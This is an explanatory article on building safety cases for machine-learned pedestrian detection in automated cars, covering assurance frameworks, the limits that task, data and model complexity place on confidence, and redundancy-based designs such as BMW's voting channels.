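# Safety cases for machine learning in automated driving: how task complexity, data and choice of technique limit confidence

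## What a safety case is and what machine learning changes in it

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control have long asked for one, and the current safety standards for road vehicles also require one. In automated driving, much of the software that replaces the driver comes from machine learning. Engineers collect examples, usually labelled images, instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. This makes a safety case harder to produce, because safety assessors usually check software against a detailed specification, and a trained model mostly lacks one.

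### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is built from claims, which are true-or-false statements that need support. "The car can stop for any pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead" is a claim. Its support can be narrower claims (the sensors reach far enough, the brakes are strong enough) or evidence, such as test reports, analyses and inspection records. The narrower claims also need support, so the argument branches downwards until each branch ends in evidence or in an openly stated but unproved assumption.

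Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each type of element a shape. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that leads from a claim to the claims below it, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Ovals marked A and J hold assumptions and justifications. A rounded box holds context, such as a description of the roads the claim is meant to cover. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself.

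In a small example in the standard, the strategy "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" is accompanied by the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". If the list of hazards were incomplete, the top claim would lack support even if everything under the strategy were flawless, with a test report for each listed hazard. Engineers can make a decent attempt at a complete list for a lift, but nobody has shown how to do so for a car in a city. The working group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

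### The driving system and its pedestrian detector

An automated driving system takes over steering, braking and accelerating from a human driver. Its designers restrict it to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend it to work. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, in which cameras and other sensors deliver raw data and a perception component turns the data into a list of objects with positions. A tracking component follows those objects and estimates where they are heading, and a decision component then chooses an action for the brakes, accelerator and steering. Machine learning is hardest to avoid in perception, because nobody has managed to write rules that pick a person out of a crowded street scene.

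One example is a camera-based pedestrian detector for a driverless car on city streets. A deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, draws a box around each person it finds in the frames from a forward-facing camera. A single high-definition colour frame is about six million numbers, and no single number shows that a person is present. The detector can fail dangerously by missing someone. It can also report someone who isn't there, in which case the car brakes hard needlessly and the vehicle behind may run into it.

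In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a system with an easier task than the city detector's. Their emergency-braking function, SMIRK, runs in a simulator with a camera and a radar. They deliberately kept its ODD small: a single-lane rural road, clear daytime weather, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. A human driver stays in charge and can still brake, so the team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, but it rated "ghost braking" as almost impossible for the driver to control. The city detector has no driver to catch a missed pedestrian, so it has to be better than SMIRK on much harder streets.

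### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a bug in the braking code. But a car can also injure someone because the pedestrian detector's network misses a person in an image, even though the chips work and the code runs as written.

Something similar happened when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three cars with pedestrian emergency braking towards a dummy in the dark. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down when the dummy wore clothing with reflective strips like those roadworkers wear, though the published results give no sign that any part was broken. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), a Subaru stopped short of the dummy in every trial but one, when it shed more than 80% of its speed. David Kidd,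 who led the study, suggests in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a walking person but probably confused the sensors.

ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In its terms, the reflective strip is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the environment that exposes a weakness in the system and can lead to a hazard. The weakness may be a specification insufficiency, which is a gap or error in the requirements, or a performance insufficiency, which is a shortfall in how well the built system meets them. Here it would be a specification insufficiency if the engineers never listed reflective clothing among the things their system had to handle, and a performance insufficiency if they listed it and the system failed anyway. An outsider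 can't tell which it was, and IIHS does not know why the two systems struggled.

In the process Borg and colleagues summarise, developers analyse each risk, look for its triggering conditions, and change the function wherever its response is unacceptable. They verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. They may stop once they estimate that the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough to satisfy the acceptance criterion, which is often a failure or accident rate. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attack.

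Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, put the goal into symbols. Let i be an input, say one camera frame, and M(i) the model's output for it. A(i) is true when the input satisfies the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the car. G(i, M(i)) is true when the output is what safety requires. A perfect detector would satisfy:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

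No realistic learned model manages that, so the safety case has to establish something weaker, which one can write as a limit on failures:

P( G(i, M(i)) is false, given that A(i) is true ) ≤ acceptance criterion

Each input counts here in proportion to how often it occurs in the ODD, but nobody can look up how often a child appears from behind a parked van at dusk in the rain. A failure rate measured on test images therefore matches the real one only to the extent that the mix of images resembles the mix of situations on the street. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the resulting lack of knowledge about whether a safety case is complete and valid.

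### The software safety principles, and where a network falls short

Ordinary software also has weaknesses, so identifying what is new about a neural network takes some care. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, offers a useful basis for comparison. It identifies four principles shared by the software standards of aviation, railways, cars and other industries, plus one about confidence that applies to all four, hence "4+1".

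Principle 1 is that developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. At this level the software is a black box, so the principle applies to a neural network as well as to any other software. But Hawkins and colleagues want the requirements to be concrete and verifiable. One of their examples is an infusion pump that registered a single keystroke as several and could deliver 100 millilitres an hour when the nurse had entered 10. A requirement that one keystroke registers once is easy to write. An equivalent requirement for the pedestrian detector needs a definition of a pedestrian, which has to account for difficult cases such as someone on an e-scooter, someone half inside a car, or a toddler on a parent's shoulders. Designers intend more than they manage to specify, and engineers call the difference the semantic gap.

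Principle 2 is that the intent of the requirements survives when developers break them down into more detailed ones. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The high-level requirement that spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air was sound. The detailed requirements allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with its loaded wheel skidding on water. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers shut as specified, and two people died.

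The Warsaw accident is usually treated as a warning about ordinary software, but it also shows an advantage of such software. The condition was written down, so anyone could later read it and see where "12 tons on each leg" differs from "on the ground". The pedestrian detector has no such written condition, and this is the widest of the gaps. Machine learning development, as Paterson and colleagues describe it, typically replaces detailed specifications with representative data sets. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is linked to the network's trained weights only through a large set of images, and no individual weight corresponds to any requirement. If the network fails to detect people in reflective strips, engineers cannot point to a clause that caused the failure.

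Principle 3 is that the software satisfies its requirements. A team can treat every failure of conventional code as a bug, but a detector's requirements allow some failures. SMIRK must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and may miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. Meeting those figures does not show which pedestrians the detector misses. Misses scattered at random over frames do little harm, since the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later, but the same percentage would be a disaster if every missed pedestrian were a wheelchair user. Borg and colleagues partly address this by also requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. This limits repeated misses, but the remaining 1% of sequences could still all involve one kind of person. Mathematical proof is of limited help so far. Paterson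 and colleagues report that the methods do not scale to many of the networks that industry uses. The methods have mainly succeeded in proving that small changes to a particular image leave the output unchanged.

Principle 4 is that developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. Hawkins and colleagues describe a 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth. Years earlier, the aircraft's software had correctly excluded a failed accelerometer, but after a restart it no longer treated that unit as faulty. When the back-up failed, the software started using the faulty unit again. An engineer might have caught this by working through the design and asking how a restart affects each stored fault. This is harder with a neural network because few of its parts can be interpreted individually. Developers find its unexpected behaviour mostly by testing inputs,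 so they must first think of which inputs to test, such as a reflective jacket.

The final principle, the "+1", is that confidence should be proportional to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear station, a computerised protection system shares its job with an independent hard-wired one, so the software needs less evidence than it would alone. ISO 26262 recommends methods for conventional car software according to the level of risk. In 2023, Burton and Herd found no industry consensus on which methods were sufficient for learned components, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation.

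### The usual argument for a learned component

Where engineers cannot trace requirements into the model, they have widened the argument to cover the data, the choice of design and monitoring after release, as well as test results. Burton and Herd assembled a typical argument of this kind from earlier work and numbered its claims G1 to G6. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York, builds much the same argument in the order of development. Each of its six stages has a GSN template for developers to fill in, and the full process produces 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts. The two schemes match roughly as follows.

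| Claim | What has to hold for the pedestrian detector | Nearest AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | It meets its safety requirements under stated assumptions | 1. Scoping |
| G2 | Those requirements are complete and consistent | 2. Requirements |
| G3 | The training and test data are sufficient | 3. Data management |
| G4 | The type of model and the design are capable of the task | 4. Model learning |
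| G5 | Evaluation shows that the trained model meets the requirements | 5. Verification |
| G6 | Weaknesses that emerge in use get noticed and dealt with | 6. Deployment |

The main task for G1, the top claim, is to turn a hazard into a numerical requirement. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a stop-sign detector. They start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet over that distance and how many frames of each sign the camera will capture. From these they derive a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

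Under G2, the developers restate such requirements in terms that suit a learned model. For the stop signs, all three requirements become one threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The average can stay above 0.90 while one of the three original requirements fails, so Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that all three are met. The score also has to hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Their table of conditions gives 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. Detecting pedestrians would add variation in clothing, posture, luggage and the presence of other pedestrians.

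G3 covers what Burton and Herd call the implicit specification, which comes from the choice of data. Under AMLAS, developers assess whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign illustration, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads lack. They also add synthetic images because few of the originals show heavy rain. The claim about data is easier to support in a small simulated world such as SMIRK's. Its developers generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, using only eight figures from the simulator's catalogue. They used three figures for training, two for their own tests and three for the final verification. They could describe the whole population of the ODD from the catalogue, which would not be possible for a real city.

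For G4, developers argue that the kind of model they chose can do the job and that the surrounding design catches some of its mistakes. SMIRK, for example, has a "safety cage" that rejects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike the data on which the model was trained and tested. Burton and Herd see a problem with this approach for a city detector, because developers need a good description of normal input to define what is unlike the data, and that description was already in doubt under G2.

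G5, the part most people would think of as the safety case, involves running the model on images its developers have never used and counting the errors. Paterson and colleagues want testers to choose those images with an adversarial mindset and to favour awkward combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Burton and Herd doubt that error counts alone will give enough confidence, because a network can react very differently to inputs that look nearly the same. They add separate claims for properties such as robustness.

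G6 is needed because streets and software change after release, which makes the assumptions outdated. The developers have to show that they would notice a shift in the inputs, that they could restrict or withdraw the system, and that an update which fixes one weakness does not introduce another. They also have to check the move from the laboratory to the car's computer. In the stop-sign example, the on-board version stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team has to run its verification again.

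The argument therefore has a part for each issue, and the dispute is about how much confidence each part can justify. The stop-sign detector exists only as an example on paper. Borg and colleagues consider their evidence for SMIRK's learned component sufficient, but only inside its simulator, and they insist that SMIRK should never be used in a real vehicle. AMLAS has been applied in healthcare, aerospace and cars, but Paterson and colleagues still list open questions about how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid. Those questions fall under G2, G3 and G6.

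Burton and Herd report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. They also cite earlier work in which Burton and others made a convincing case for a simple function, using a simple learning method whose properties they could determine with high certainty. The city pedestrian detector has neither advantage. The point between these two functions at which the argument stops being convincing seems to depend on the complexity of the task and its surroundings, the data, and the type of model.

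## The view that three kinds of complexity limit confidence

In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* (2023), Burton and Herd of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich try to explain why a safety argument that works for a simple learned function breaks down for a complex one. They hold that what engineers can argue depends on the complexity of the task and its environment, on the observations used to develop the function (chiefly the training and test data), and on the complexity of the model. They treat each as a continuum. For a pedestrian detector, the question becomes how much safety anyone could demonstrate for that detector on the streets where it will operate, rather than whether machine learning is safe.

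### From complexity to doubt

Their longer paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, takes its definition of "complex" from complexity science. A system is complex if some of its behaviour emerges from interactions between its parts, and nobody could predict that behaviour from knowing the parts and their interactions. City traffic is a good example, as when a delivery van double-parks, cyclists swing out around it, and a pedestrian loses a clear view of the road. Burton and Herd also apply the idea to images, arguing that "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon for a system that receives only pixel values, because the concept exists at a different level from the pixels.

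Complexity limits what engineers can know in advance. Burton and Herd call the missing knowledge "uncertainty" and sort it by where it arises. The environment may be impossible to model completely. Observations of it are imperfect because sensors have limited resolution, a limited field of view and noise. The technical system that interprets the observations contains algorithms and learned models, any of which may be wrong. The scheme comes from a taxonomy of human decision-making and also applies to human drivers. A driver who misjudges a crossing may have met something strange, seen it badly or drawn the wrong conclusion.

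Uncertainty then leads to the two kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448. Specification insufficiencies follow from the semantic gap, which Burton and Herd attribute to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human told to watch out for pedestrians can interpret the instruction using a lifetime of seeing people, whereas a detector has only its requirements and data. Performance insufficiencies can come from a mismatch between model and task. A model that is too simple misses relevant relationships, and one that is too flexible fits noise in the training data.

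Burton (2022) had already explained in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* how such a weakness leads to harm, adapting a standard model of how faults spread through a computer system. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. The model produces an erroneous output only when it receives a triggering input. A post-processing step, such as a plausibility check, may still compensate for the error. If it doesn't, and the error can lead to an unsafe action, Burton counts this as a safety-related failure.

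Suppose the city detector's training images included hardly anyone wearing reflective strips. Months of testing might not reveal this gap, and the network could then fail to detect a roadworker walking past at night. The car might still brake if its tracking software had kept the roadworker's position from earlier frames. Engineers can therefore intervene at several points, by collecting better data before release or by adding checks that run in the car. They can also trace a failure to its cause, though Burton warns that this is harder when nobody can explain the model's results. An engineer investigating the missed roadworker would have to guess whether the strips, the darkness or the posture caused the failure.

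The chain ends with the safety assessor, who has to judge the remaining weaknesses from the evidence alone. The assessor's doubt is the assurance uncertainty. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) adopts this account but rephrases assurance uncertainty as residual risk, since the risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This wording is convenient for engineers who already work with risk, but it blurs the useful distinction between doubt and danger. A detector could be very safe and still leave the assessor with a lot of doubt, because no one can show that it is safe.

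### The formulas

Burton and Herd call their goal a safety contract, under which the model's output M(i) must meet the guarantee G(i, M(i)) for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A(i). Writing G takes most of the work. Burton notes that engineers have to define a pedestrian and also decide how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is allowed to miss one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

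The acceptance condition, which tolerates some failures, gives each input its weight explicitly:

(sum of P_ODD(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) are both true) ÷ (sum of P_ODD(i) over inputs where A(i) is true) ≥ AC

P_ODD(i) is the probability of input i in the ODD, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all inputs. The division gives the probability that the detector's output is right, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion stated as a success rate, so if the car can tolerate failure on at most 1% of inputs, AC is 0.99.

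Nobody knows P_ODD for a city, so a team has to work from samples. It can count failures among them to get an estimated failure rate, λ:

λ = (number of samples j where A(j) is true and G(j, M(j)) is false) ÷ (number of samples j where A(j) is true)

The calculation no longer includes P_ODD, so it counts every sample equally, whether the sample shows something the car encounters hourly or once a year. This weakens the inference the team would like to make, that the acceptance condition holds if 1 − λ ≥ AC.

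Teams often have to make another substitution, because they may be unable to measure G directly. They then measure properties that they believe are related to it. One is robustness to sensor noise. Another is calibration, which means that when the model reports detections with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. If Q(j, M(j)) is true when the output for sample j has the chosen properties, the safety case relies on this approximation:

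(number of samples where A(j) and Q(j, M(j)) are both true) ÷ (number of samples where A(j) is true) ≈ (the weighted success rate in the acceptance condition)

Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the real failure rate the "assurance gap". Nobody knows its size. Statistics can narrow part of it, but the rest depends on whether the assumptions are appropriate, and engineers have to justify those in words.

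### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests the city detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian within 50 metres. G is true when the detector draws a box around the pedestrian, and AC is 0.99. The last column gives the real mix of situations on the street, which the team does not know.

| Situation | Test images | Missed | Miss rate | Share on the street |
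|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 27 | 0.3% | 70% |
| Dry night | 900 | 18 | 2% | 22% |
| Rainy night | 100 | 20 | 20% | 8% |

The detector misses 65 people in 10,000 images, so λ is 0.65% and 1 − λ is 0.9935. That is above 0.99, and the detector passes. Weighting the same miss rates by the street's mix gives a different answer:

0.70 × 0.3% + 0.22 × 2% + 0.08 × 20% = 0.21% + 0.44% + 1.60% = 2.25%

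The real success rate is 0.9775, so the detector fails the criterion, and its failure rate is more than three times the estimate. Every miss rate in the table was correct, but the team took only 1% of its images on rainy nights, and 8% of the pedestrians on the street appear in those conditions. Rainy nights account for about 70% of the real misses.

A team that learned the real mix could correct the estimate by reweighting it, without collecting new images. But it would still have only 100 images from rainy nights. With 20 misses in those 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 13% to 29%. That uncertainty alone would put the overall failure rate between roughly 1.7% and 3%. This calculation also assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive frames from one drive are not. Burton notes that lower target failure rates require more exact estimates.

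A row missing from the table is a more serious problem. Suppose that 1% of the pedestrians on the street wear reflective strips, that the detector misses 60% of them, and that none of them appear in the test set. The real failure rate rises to about 2.8%, while λ stays at 0.65%. Reweighting cannot correct λ, because the test set has no images of these pedestrians. Adding another 100,000 images of the same three kinds would only make the team more confident in the wrong failure rate.

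Looking for such cases on purpose can make the test set less representative. Burton wants test inputs to be both representative and good at revealing failures, but one set of images can rarely be both. If the team fills its test set with rainy nights, it will learn more about the detector's weaknesses, but λ will be too high. To convert that figure into a real failure rate, the team needs P_ODD again.

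In experiments reported in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), single-value estimates of common machine-learning metrics tended to overestimate how well the models performed. This gives some support to the warning about λ, although the experiments did not measure how large the overestimate would be on a real street.

Burton therefore wants the argument to combine failure counts with evidence that particular weaknesses in the model stay within bounds and that checks in the running car stop the remaining errors from becoming failures. A team that understands why its detector misses people on rainy nights has better grounds for predicting how the detector will behave on a rainy night that isn't in its data.

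### Where the argument runs out

Burton and Herd draw cautious conclusions about three cases. If the environment and task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system's behaviour with high certainty, an argument that they keep developing and evaluating "may eventually" give enough confidence. If the specification is fairly certain but the system's behaviour is not, as when a deep neural network learns a well-defined and relatively simple task, a convincing argument "might also" be possible. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, a convincing argument for an acceptably low residual risk is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

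The best argument for this view is that knowledge of the world and knowledge of the system can each make up for a lack of the other. If engineers can describe the world well, they can test an opaque network on a representative sample of situations and trust the results. If they understand the system, they can work out how it will behave in situations they never listed. If they have neither kind of knowledge, they don't know which situations they left out and can't predict what the network will do in them. More of the same testing won't fix this, as the missing row showed.

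Burton and Herd connect this with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. A person deciding under risk knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown. Where complete certainty is impossible, a safety case should allow a decision under risk. Applying the acceptance condition is such a decision, since it requires P_ODD. An approver who accepts λ without good grounds for the mix of samples is deciding under uncertainty, even though having a number makes it look like a decision under risk.

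The existing examples are compatible with the thesis. SMIRK combines an opaque network with a tiny, well-described simulated world, and the chassis-control function for which Burton and others made a convincing safety case had a simple task and a simple model. Because both examples are easy, their success can't show that a convincing safety case is impossible for harder ones. That claim rests on reasoning, and a new method for describing streets or explaining networks could overturn it. Burton and Herd allow for this by limiting the claim to current methods.

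The conclusion also leaves out observations, which the thesis names as a factor alongside the task and the model. Its three outcomes concern only the environment, the task and the system. Data may have been left out because a poor specification affects the choice of training and test data, as Burton and Herd say. But data can be bad for other reasons. If labellers had marked half the images wrongly, the safety case would fail even with a simple task and a well-understood model.

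One remedy Burton and Herd suggest is to require a pedestrian detector to find every obstacle, not just pedestrians. Engineers would then not have to decide how to classify a toddler on someone's shoulders. But a car that cannot tell people from other obstacles would have less basis for predicting which obstacles will move into the road.

They also suggest tighter restrictions on where the car may drive. As the developers gain experience and their doubts shrink, they could lift those restrictions step by step, repeating the safety assessment each time. So the thesis leaves room for learned detectors in cars, as long as the cars aren't allowed to drive throughout the city from the start.

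Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) restate the position in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, but pay more attention to remedies. They recommend causal models of the environment and the system, which would let engineers make more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete. They expect a combination of such methods to partly close the gaps, but think some assurance uncertainty will remain as an inherent consequence of complexity. They therefore want developers to keep revising the argument and to be open about how strong it is.

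### A limit without a number

The thesis is hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of how complex a driving task is, and so no threshold for "high" complexity. Two assessors could accept everything Burton and Herd say and still disagree about whether a particular bus lane in Hamburg is simple enough, and neither could prove the other wrong. The reasoning could also become circular if people call a task too complex because a safety argument for it failed, then explain the failure by the complexity.

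Burton and Herd point to one candidate measure of complexity from learning theory, sample complexity, which is the number of examples that a model needs to learn a task reliably. Sample complexity depends on how flexible the model is. Theorists often express this flexibility as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model could separate into two classes in every possible way. That dimension is hard to measure for real networks. The theory's guarantees also require that training examples be independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the second requirement assumes that the problem in the worked example does not occur. Burton and Herd acknowledge that these conditions often do not hold in practice, and the first item on their research agenda is a better definition of task and environmental complexity.

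Much of the support for the thesis comes from Burton's own collaborations. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) likewise argues that open surroundings and AI lead to emergent complexity, which makes assurance uncertain. Burton also co-wrote *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), the most concrete attempt here to grade systems. It scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions and plots the scores on a radar chart. One of its worked examples grades three components of an automated driving system: emergency braking, overtaking on highways, and driving through junctions.

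| Dimension | Emergency braking | Highway overtaking | Junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth of functionality | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Depth of functionality | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence from oversight | 2 | 1 | 0 |

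Each score has a written description. For environmental diversity, a 2 means few types of element, typically fewer than five, with few interactions between them, and a 5 means the types and possible interactions are unbounded. Underspecification rises as engineers write fewer explicit rules and leave more for the system to learn. In this example, the scores in the last two rows follow the opposite pattern from the rest. The junction component faces the hardest surroundings, so it still needs frequent human intervention and constant monitoring.

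The chart makes a vague impression of difficulty easier to discuss, and it shows at once that junctions are harder than emergency braking. It is less helpful for the pedestrian detector, because a low score for emergency braking as a whole can hide the part that is hardest to argue for. Emergency braking gets only 1 for underspecification because rules make most of its decisions, although it relies on learned models to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It gets 2 for environmental diversity because those are only a few types of element, but the variety that makes a safety case difficult is mostly within one type, in all the ways a pedestrian can look.

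INSYTE also covers the three factors unevenly. Several of its dimensions cover the task and environment, and some cover the design of the system, but none measures whether the training data are adequate or whether anyone can explain the model's behaviour.

Porter and colleagues tried INSYTE with sixteen researchers and practitioners in two rounds. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work, and most found it manageable, though some struggled to choose between neighbouring levels, especially 2 and 3. Porter and colleagues accept that grading takes judgement and suggest choosing the higher level when in doubt. Their trial measured usability and usefulness. It did not test whether people grading the same system independently would agree, which they would need to do for INSYTE to work as a measure of complexity.

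They propose that safety engineers identify the risks associated with particular patterns of scores and then reduce them, for example by choosing less varied surroundings. They also suggest that regulators and insurers might calculate an overall risk score. For now, the levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so adding them up would mean little, and no pattern marks the point beyond which a safety case becomes unconvincing. Finding that point would require applying the same framework to a range of cases and varying the environment, the task and the system to see which changes affect confidence in the argument, much as Burton and Herd proposed in 2023.

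## The view that system design should carry the argument

Safety engineers have long built dependable systems out of parts they did not fully trust, as at Sizewell B, where a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Many designers of automated cars want to treat a learned pedestrian detector the same way. They would combine it with other sensors, simple checks and a safe way of stopping, and base the top claim of the safety case on the whole system. The network could then stay opaque, provided it fails rarely enough for the rest of the car to compensate.

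Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this view the "dependability perspective" in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical component. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they place as little trust as possible in the learned parts. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness perspective", under which engineers seek confidence in the learned component itself, but see a spectrum of designs between the two.

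### What voting buys

A car might have three separate channels for detecting pedestrians, one using a camera, one using radar, and one using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The car brakes if at least two channels detect someone, a rule that engineers call two-out-of-three voting. An error in one channel alone therefore cannot stop the car from braking for a pedestrian or make it brake when nobody is there.

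If the channels fail independently, the vote goes wrong when exactly two of them miss the pedestrian or when all three do:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is 3 failures in a million, more than 300 times fewer than with one channel alone, achieved without explaining or improving any network.

Voting also saves test data. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. They chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism. In one example, engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Zero misses in 1,000 does not prove a miss rate of zero, so they estimate each rate as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters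 + 2). This formula follows from treating every possible rate as equally likely before the test. It gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, and the vote then fails with probability:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 11 ÷ 1002² ≈ 0.000011

A team that tested the car as a black box would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, about 100 times as much data as a team that used its knowledge of the design.

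Redundancy reduces the amount of labelled data needed by more as the safety target gets stricter. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled images a team would need to prove that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, it would need 1.5 trillion. Two independent subsystems would cut that to about 52 million, and three would cut it to about 1.5 million, which a large company could conceivably label.

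### How BMW carries the uncertainty through the car

The main worked example in the BMW framework is a motorway lane partly blocked by a car that has stopped between lanes. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the developers allow this scenario to cause one fatal accident per billion hours, the system may fail in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the encounters, or one in two million. Staging two million flawless runs on a test track is impractical.

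Werling and colleagues give the car three channels, each with its own neural network trained on its own data set. Each channel runs a simple check and requests emergency braking when an object comes closer than the safe stopping distance. A voting system applies the brakes when two channels request it. A separate "comfort channel" handles normal driving, but the safety argument does not depend on it because the voting system can override it.

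A late detection can still save a life, but simple voting arithmetic counts every detection as either a success or a failure. The framework accounts for late detections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node holds the probabilities of one quantity and arrows run from causes to effects. The car's speed and the other vehicle's position and angle affect how far away each channel detects that vehicle. The detection distances affect when the car brakes, which determines the collision speed and then the chance of injury. A computer draws random conditions and three detection distances that fit them, then follows the arrows to an injury probability. It repeats this 100,000 times and averages the results.

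In one such draw, with invented numbers, the car is travelling at 60 km/h and its channels detect the obstacle at 35, 20 and 12 metres. The second request for braking therefore comes at 20 metres. The car travels 5 metres during a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, which leaves 15 metres for braking. It needs about 20 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. A pass-or-fail count would treat this as a total failure, even though braking halved the speed.

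According to the first simulation of the blocked lane, the design would cause about 1.1 severe or fatal injury accidents per million hours, whereas human drivers in the example cause 0.15 per million hours in all scenarios together. The main reason was speed. At higher speeds all three channels detected the obstacle later, so voting among them gave little protection, and the car also needed more room to stop.

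The engineers in the example noticed that blocked lanes occur beside congested ones. Instead of training better networks, they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the risk within budget. This is a strong example in favor of the method, because the calculation exposed a shared weakness and a simple rule dealt with it.

The calculation could identify speed as a factor only because someone had included it in the diagram. Werling and colleagues look for such factors with designed experiments on a test track. In a simulated illustration, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time failed to reveal that the other car's angle mattered, while 96 runs covering all 16 combinations of four factors revealed both its effect and an interaction between angle and speed. But they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazardous scenario, and experimenters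 won't include a factor that nobody suspects.

ISO 26262 currently lets engineers build redundant parts to a lower standard only if each part meets the original safety requirement by itself. A channel that sometimes misses obstacles does not meet it, so engineers cannot use a lighter development process for such channels just because the system votes on their outputs.

### Guards, and what they can perceive

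BMW's three channels all use machine learning, but Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer the last line of defence not to. They want a guard, a component that checks the learned system while it runs and overrides it when a check fails. If engineers can build the guard conventionally and verify it thoroughly, they need to assume little about the system it guards. The ideal case is a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, since ordinary navigation software can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary.

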